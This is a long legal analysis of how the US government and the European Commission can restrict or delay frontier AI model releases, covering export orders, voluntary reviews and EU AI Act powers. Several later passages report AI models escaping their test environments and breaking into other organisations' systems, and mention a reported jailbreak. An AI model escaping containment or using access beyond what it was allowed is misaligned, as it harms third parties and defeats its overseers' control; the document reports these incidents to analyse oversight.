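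Officials already suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm calls a requirement imposed on these grounds for every country and every use "without precedent".

The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with the rule's reference to "specific exports". It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could identify, and it cut off AISI, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Neither posed the same risk of diversion as an anonymous account. Lutnick tacitly conceded part of this point when he exempted the employees two weeks later.

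In the 2018 Act, Congress said that the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary", after full consideration of their economic effects, and that controls by one country work less well when foreign suppliers offer the same thing. Anthropic's later tests, in which a Chinese model found the same flaws that Fable had found, would have been a good example of that last point. But these are broad statements of policy, and a company would struggle to get a judge to enforce them.

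### How much risk is "unacceptable"?

The military-intelligence rule does not require BIS to show that the model has caused harm, or that a spy has used it or tried to. The regulation does not define "unacceptable" or set a probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

When BIS has sent no letter, the same rule requires a licence only if the exporter has "knowledge" that an item is meant for military intelligence. BIS explained in its 2009 opinion that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A letter can rest on a lower probability if officials consider the consequences serious enough.

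The emerging-technology provision requires even less evidence of danger. A technology must be "essential to the national security", and a perfectly safe model could meet that standard.

Once BIS has sent a letter, the burden of proof moves to the company, which must apply for a licence. BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule "with a presumption of denial", so the model stays blocked if neither side can prove anything.

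However, the rule Lutnick cited concerns only the military intelligence services of certain countries, so a jailbreak matters under it if it gives those services something useful. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was hardened. That is a reason to keep a hacking tool from everyone, not specifically from those services. The rule would give officials no power to act if they feared only that a lone American would use Fable to make a poison.

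### What a judge could have reviewed

A company that challenges a federal agency's decision in court usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to follow certain procedures and lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. The judge normally examines the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had when it decided.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows why the record matters. The government had to justify in court the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*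 (2026). Anthropic is also fighting the designation under a different statute in the federal appeals court in Washington, and asked that court to rehear the case in October, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Courts review export orders much less strictly. In 50 U.S.C. 4821(a), Congress exempted these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A company therefore cannot use that Act to argue that Commerce had too little evidence, ignored a better explanation or failed to give reasons. These are the arguments Anthropic would most have wanted to make about Amazon's report.

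Civil penalties are an exception, because Commerce can impose them only after offering a hearing on the record. Anthropic might therefore have obtained such a hearing by ignoring the order, leaving Fable online and waiting for a fine, but violating the order could also have led to prison terms.

Despite the exemption, a company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, for example by denying it due process or punishing its speech, or that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning that they did something Congress gave them no power to do. *Ultra vires* claims are hard to win. In one such case in 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Commerce's export blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

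This standard changes which objections to the June order are most useful. The argument that a prompt is not an export may be correct, but it depends on a close reading of definitions, and the government's reading is at least arguable. The missing public comment period is a more useful objection, because Congress said that the process "shall" include one. Another useful objection rests on the protection for "informational materials", such as books and films, which Congress has long barred the President from blocking with emergency sanctions. The Harvard essay describes this limit as absent from the export regulations, but the 2018 Act applies it to export controls too, with some exceptions, and says that the authority "may not be used" to get around it. A judge would still have to decide whether a model or its answers are similar enough to a book.

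### The lawsuit that ended too soon

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had been building its product with Fable. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order and to block its enforcement in the meantime. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

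Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It said that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that every frontier model could do what had alarmed officials. It also cited the limit on controlling informational materials. The exemption was an obvious obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim, but the other claims did not depend on that Act.

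Lutnick had addressed the order to Anthropic, so Legion first had to show that it had standing, the right to bring the case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access only because of how Anthropic chose to comply. Legion's lawyers wrote that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had simply obeyed, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion's case was considerably stronger because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, and the order itself barred them from Fable.

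No judge ruled on the order. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case when access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

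If Legion had continued its case, the government would probably have argued that it was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained for the court to resolve. Judges make exceptions when a defendant stops voluntarily and could start again, or when a dispute is likely to recur but always ends too quickly for a ruling. Legion could have tried both, since the order had lasted eighteen days and the head of BIS told Congress in July that he still had the tools to restrict models. But a court might have asked why this particular company should expect to lose access again.

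Anthropic was the obvious plaintiff, but it negotiated instead of suing. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find cooperation quicker than litigation. Cooperating is sensible for each company, but if they all do it, no court will rule on the government's reading of the law.

As a result, no court has decided whether a hosted model is technology, whether answering a prompt exports anything, or whether Commerce can use a rule about a few countries against every foreigner. Courts also haven't decided whether Commerce can impose interim controls on an AI model before the public has commented.

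### Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable

Even on the government's broadest reading, export law reaches only foreign access. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

Anthropic may be better prepared for a similar order. HSF Kramer reports that, while the models were offline, the company updated its privacy policy to say it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If a developer can check these reliably, it would only have to cut off foreigners, and any American criminals who had learned the jailbreak would still have access to the model.

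## Can a government delay a release without a legal power to forbid it?

A government can delay a release without a legal power to forbid it if the developer thinks refusing would be worse for it than waiting. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its newest model, GPT-5.6, and the company put off the public launch by thirteen days. No statute required it to wait. President Trump had signed an executive order on reviews of new models three weeks earlier, but the reviews were voluntary.

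### What the executive order provides for

Officials fought for weeks over how restrictive and compulsory Executive Order 14409 should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

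Under the text in the Federal Register, several departments design a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building would count. If it would, they can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the other trusted partners.

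The benchmark covers only hacking, so it would not capture a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave novices good advice about pathogens. The order also provides for access to a model but not for a judgment on it. It does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming on day 29, and it sets no penalty for a developer that releases the model anyway.

The White House has relied ever since on Section 3(c), which disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorises, so it prevents officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, although Axios later described it as a bar on mandatory federal licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without breaching the order.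 Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the two actions "a stark contradiction", which is fair as a comment on the policy but not on the legal text.

Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government. If officials treated the voluntary review as compulsory, a developer could not sue to make them honour the disclaimer.

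### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the administration its new model since before Anthropic's model went offline. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the new model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

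A source told Axios that the government intervened because it judged GPT-5.6 to have "Mythos-like" capability. Nobody had reported a flaw in the model's safeguards, as Amazon had with Fable, or any misuse.

OpenAI published its own evidence in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* on 26 June 2026. It had run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. The company also conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

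In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the phased release to this uncertainty and the model's increased abilities in one passage, and to the government's request in another. On social media, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch that day. The government's request was therefore probably decisive, although OpenAI had some doubts of its own.

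It is less clear how much control officials had over the customer list. Axios and the Associated Press described the first users as government-approved. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved each name or just received a list. The company added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

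CAISI tested the model over the following days, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

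Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The thirteen-day delay was worthwhile if officials found a serious weakness and OpenAI fixed it, but not if the changes were cosmetic. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without the test results or a list of the changes.

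### A finished framework that few people have read

The order gave officials 60 days to turn its outline into a working framework. They finished by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The framework is unclassified, although the benchmark is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told the outlet that the administration did not have to broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

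On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The public details come from people who heard about those meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the government take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. An earlier version may behave differently and lack the final safeguards, but a developer with a nearly finished product loses more from each week of delay.

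The framework excludes open models, whose weights the developer publishes. This is odd if the purpose is to catch dangerous releases in time, because nobody can undo the release of an open model. One possible reason is that a voluntary American scheme would have no influence over the Chinese companies that publish some of the strongest open models, so it would burden only their American competitors. That may justify treating open models differently, but it still leaves them unreviewed.

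Semafor noted that a company outside the meetings has to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some secrecy is defensible, because if a benchmark became public, developers could train their models to score below the threshold and attackers could learn which skills worry the NSA. Neither risk explains why the government would hide how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company can contest the result.

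Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish the framework, but accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

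Reviews still went ahead. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed it. He said the process was voluntary but that OpenAI "of course did it."

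OpenAI had also delayed Astra, but it gave its own reasons. In July, during an internal evaluation, other OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of work on safeguards before the release and mentions no government request. OpenAI began a phased launch on 3 September, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). By then OpenAI normally released powerful hacking models in stages, so it is hard to know whether officials would have had to ask for a staged release.

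### Why developers agree

The Anthropic order is the most obvious reason for OpenAI to cooperate. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Commerce had shut down Anthropic's best models within hours, and the head of BIS later told Congress that companies knew he had tools to do so again. The Center for American Progress calls the order "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". That seems right about its effect, whatever officials intended. But OpenAI had been cooperating before the order, so fear cannot fully explain its cooperation. A developer may also want the NSA's help in finding flaws, or want to share the blame if something goes wrong.

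Testing agreements had already made cooperation routine. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers had supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary. CAISI cannot veto a release, but it can give its findings to officials who have other powers. A developer that suddenly stopped sharing its models would also raise suspicion that it was hiding something.

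The government is also a large customer. It can decline to buy a model without proving that the model is dangerous, but the developer can still sell it to others. The Pentagon went further with Anthropic by labelling it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, Anthropic told Fox News Digital that the label followed months of negotiations over two uses of Claude that it wanted to exclude: the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own agreement to supply classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

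That dispute was about how the military could use a model, not whether the public could have it. But other developers could see what might happen to a company that refused the government, and that resistance sometimes works. Anthropic won its case in California, though the Washington case continues and the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September.

These pressures work best on companies that have a lot to lose in Washington, and those may not be the companies with the most dangerous models. A developer with no federal contracts, no government testers and no plans for a hosted product could ignore a request more easily than OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service identifies this gap in the executive order, whose reviews will miss models if major developers decline to take part. It adds that the criteria may be too narrow and the review too short to find the danger.

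### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", after a meeting with Trump. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan for independent audits and "robust internal controls". The administration calls the wider agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

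Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House announced two deadlines on 3 December: the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Neither the accord nor the deadlines give anyone a legal power to stop a release. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation, and a court will not enforce a "morally binding" promise. The audits could still help, because an agency that doubts a developer's testing now often has to rely on the developer's account of the results, and a competent auditor could provide a second opinion. But if the auditor found a serious fault, the company would still decide whether to delay the release, unless an official intervened using a power from another law.

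### Is this licensing under another name?

By the summer, critics were using the phrase "de facto licensing". Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the later one on the framework's open questions, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In his view, the administration now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public can have a model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it a system of "soft compliance". She said a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, was more cautious, calling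 the order "voluntary in form" while pointing out how much machinery it set up.

The administration's reply is legally correct. Under a licensing system, an unlicensed release is illegal, whereas OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule, because Commerce had sent it no letter. The government would then have had to either accept the release or use export controls, whose application to hosted models is doubtful.

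The critics predict that officials would respond to a refusal with export controls, and they believe every developer knows this. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, so the prediction is untested. In the nearest case, by the government's account, Anthropic declined a request to withdraw Fable and received a binding order the same day. That is only one case, and it concerned a reported jailbreak, but it is enough to make a cautious company comply.

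The present arrangement is in some respects worse for developers than a licence would be, because a licensing agency usually has published criteria, a deadline for its decision and a route of appeal. Five Democratic senators asked for all three in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), sent on 3 August. They also asked how the administration would record officials' requests for changes to a model, whether made "formally or informally", and what legal authority supported any such requests, including where officials had raised the possibility of export controls if the company did not make the changes. The letter does not allege that this had happened.

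Conner also worries about favouritism. An administration could secretly choose one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and exclude the other's, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead. He gives no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that under secret rules, outsiders could not tell a legitimate delay from a corrupt one.

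### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

The leading case on informal pressure is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). In 2018 Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing their breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

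Officials may criticise, argue and ask, but they may not threaten to use the government's power to punish or suppress speech, whether they threaten the speaker or the speaker's business partners. A court considers whether a reasonable person would have understood the official's conduct, in context, as such a threat. It weighs four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

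The evidence on these points is mixed for the GPT-5.6 request. Officials had power over OpenAI, or at least claimed a power they had just used against its competitor. OpenAI publicly disliked the restriction. But both sides described the talks as cooperative, and nobody has reported that an official mentioned consequences. A judge might infer a threat from the timing, since an official who has just shut down one company does not need to state the danger to the next. The facts also fit an ordinary request about a risk that both sides took seriously.

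Even a clear threat might not be enough for a claim under *Vullo*, which protects speech. If an official had told OpenAI to wait two weeks or face export controls, solely out of concern about hacking, OpenAI would have to argue that releasing a model is itself speech, or that the security concern was a pretext for punishing its opinions. Anthropic had a much better speech claim against the Pentagon because the judge found that officials had punished its criticism. The clearest violation would be a demand about content, such as officials agreeing to stop delaying a model once it gave more favourable answers about the President. Conner finds secret demands of this kind easy to imagine, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

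A developer could instead argue, without raising free speech, that officials had exceeded their powers. An informal request to wait helps the government here, because courts generally review an agency's final decisions and such a request is not clearly a decision. The official can say, as the White House did, that the company was always free to go ahead.

Customers who lost access would find it even harder to challenge the government in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, led to the removals. A business shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview could cite OpenAI's statement that it had limited access at the government's request. But the business would still need to show that the government had violated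 its legal rights, and a two-week delay in getting a new product does not usually violate anyone's rights.

In the insurance case, the NRA sued rather than Lloyd's, which still had to deal with its regulator. OpenAI is in a similar position because it will need officials' goodwill for future models. Altman said in July that he expected the next review to go more smoothly. A lawsuit would have put that at risk, might have provoked the formal order that OpenAI had avoided, and was very unlikely to finish in time to help. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, while the NRA waited six years for the Supreme Court to rule that its case could proceed. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

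## Can the European Commission restrict a model because it suspects a risk?

The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU without proving that it has hurt anyone. It is unsettled how strong the Commission's suspicion must be, because the EU AI Act sets a threshold for demanding safeguards but none for demanding a withdrawal, and no court has ruled on either. The Commission may do better to argue that the model was poorly tested than that it is dangerous. The Act obliges developers to test their most capable models properly, so inadequate testing can itself break the law.

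### Which models and which duties

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread at scale. The risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on matters such as public health and security. A model can therefore pose a systemic risk in law before it has harmed anyone.

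In practice, the main test is whether training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 51, a model above that threshold is presumed to belong in the category, and the Commission can add models below it that are just as capable. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and offers it under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can also argue that its model does not belong in the category, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*.

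According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of these models must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, as part of this. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A provider has to notify the Commission that its model exists, but it can release the model without waiting for approval or a reply.

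The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Newer frontier models get no grace period.

### What signing the Code of Practice proves

"State of the art" is a vague instruction for a company deciding how many testers to hire. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under its safety chapter, a signatory normally gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks and tests by launch.

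A signatory can point to the Code as useful evidence that it complies with the Act, but not as a guarantee. Under *Article 55*, only a provider that follows a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised) is legally presumed to comply. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show that its own methods are "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

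Breaking a promise in the Code does not automatically break the Act, but a company that skipped a test it had promised to run would struggle to argue that its testing was adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists some of their promises, including reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Meta refused to sign in 2025. It still had the same legal duties but lacked the easiest way to show that it was meeting them.

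### What the Commission needs before it can act

The Commission needs more evidence to use some of its powers than others. Most of these powers come from the Act, but the power to impose an urgent interim block comes from procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August.

| Power | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | A need for them in order to assess compliance |
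| Evaluate the model itself (Article 92) | Insufficient information from the provider, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Ask for safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose an urgent interim block (2026 rules) | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
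| Fine the provider (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, after a hearing |

A request under Article 91 must state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. Trade secrets in the documents are not grounds for refusal, because Article 78 requires officials to keep them confidential. But this confidentiality means the public may never see the test results behind a decision.

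If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. The 2026 rules allow the Office to ask for extensive access, including the model's weights, the computers that host it and anything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. It may appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in the previous 12 months.

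A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. A simple majority of members must approve the alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert does not itself restrict the model, and the Commission can investigate a systemic risk without one.

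Before using most of these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers, during a dialogue about possible measures, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement with Washington in June was similar, except that no public decision explained why Anthropic's promises were enough.

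### What "serious and substantiated concern" covers

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure from a provider. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can ask for mitigation measures, such as a better filter. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses any of these requests.

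The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the clause on mitigation. That clause requires the concern to come from an evaluation under Article 92, so an official who merely distrusts the developer's paperwork cannot yet demand a better filter on that ground. "Substantiated" means the concern needs some evidence, but the Act does not specify how much. It does not set a probability threshold or explain whether a dangerous laboratory result is enough when the finished product has safeguards.

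The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation or a serious concern. Read literally, it makes withdrawing a model easier than demanding a filter for it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the powers are available when the AI Office identifies non-compliance or serious systemic risk. That is a sensible reading, but it goes beyond the words of the clause.

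A judge would probably not read the clause so literally. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a withdrawal can hardly be "necessary" if a filter would solve the problem. The Commission would therefore be wise to gather at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a filter. But the gap could help the Commission when a provider blocks the evaluation. If a restriction always required an evaluation, a provider could avoid the restriction by refusing access and paying the fine.

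Another gap in the first clause is that it covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duty to test for systemic risks. Because Article 53 requires providers to document their testing, the Commission can use the clause to demand better records of a provider's tests, but apparently not to demand better tests. To get those, it would have to evaluate the model and ask for mitigation, threaten a fine for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model until the provider had run them.

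### Thin test results a week before launch

Suppose an American developer sends the AI Office its safety report a week before it plans to launch its model in Europe. In the report, the model scores poorly on a biology benchmark, but there is no mention of any attempt to draw out its full abilities or get past its safeguards. The report therefore does not establish whether the model is dangerous or safe.

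Officials could call the provider that afternoon and ask it to wait. If it refused, they could send a formal request on Tuesday for the missing results. The Act sets no minimum time for a reply, so they could ask for one by Thursday. But the 2026 rules require the Commission to consider the provider's interests when it sets a deadline, and the provider can ask for an extension.

If Thursday's reply contained just as little information, the AI Office would have grounds to evaluate the model. It could appoint members of the scientific panel without advertising for experts. But it could hardly consult the Board, arrange access and complete good tests by Monday. The US review of GPT-5.6, by comparison, delayed that model's launch by thirteen days.

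The Commission could instead try to restrict the model without an evaluation, but the provider normally has a right to be heard first. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives AI providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The provider must be told the exact grounds for a measure and normally given at least ten working days to respond before it takes effect. The model would already be on sale by then.

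Article 18 makes an exception for urgent measures based on health, safety or other public interests. The authority can then act before hearing the company, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The 2026 rules also let the Commission issue an interim order before it opens formal proceedings. Such an order can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

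To issue the interim order, the Commission would need a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the Act. The missing adversarial tests might be enough. The Commission would also need to show urgency because of a risk of serious damage. That is harder, because a thin report gives little evidence of what the model can do. Officials might rely on dangerous results from the developer's previous model, or from a rival's model of similar ability. They would have a stronger case if the developer planned to publish the weights.

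On paper, the Commission could block the model before Monday, but it would need some evidence of danger as well as doubts about the tests. If it had only doubts, the model would probably go on sale while the evaluation continued. A few weeks later, the Commission might have enough evidence to ask for a safeguard or a withdrawal. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so Americans could keep using the model.

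A fine would take much longer. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can also see the documents the findings rely on, with other companies' secrets removed.

Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. A developer competing closely with rivals might still decide that an early launch was worth the risk of a fine.

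### The first four months of enforcement

In May 2026, Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* reported that the Commission had held several meetings with Anthropic about the Mythos model without gaining access to it. A spokesperson promised that the Commission would get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began.

The Commission has few staff to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers it needed but lacked the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

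The Commission began with formal requests for information, the first of which it had sent by 21 September. It asked providers how they secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

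Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

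On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

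A formal investigation would be a step towards a fine, but would not itself take a model off the market. The Commission also does not need to open one before restricting a model. It has announced no restriction on OpenAI or Anthropic, even though their models' break-ins are much stronger evidence of risk than a thin safety report. Officials may think the companies have fixed the problem, or may doubt that their powers cover it.

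The simplest case against OpenAI may be over a missing report, which is much easier to prove than inadequate testing. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

### Does the research exemption cover testing before release?

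Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. If this exemption is as broad as it sounds, the Commission may have nothing to enforce in the week before a launch, when a block would be most useful.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as one its developer has put into service. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this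 to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible for the damage, but it does not show that the Act gives the AI Office the job of pursuing them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company offers something for sale or use. An escaped model has caused trouble without anyone offering it for sale or use.

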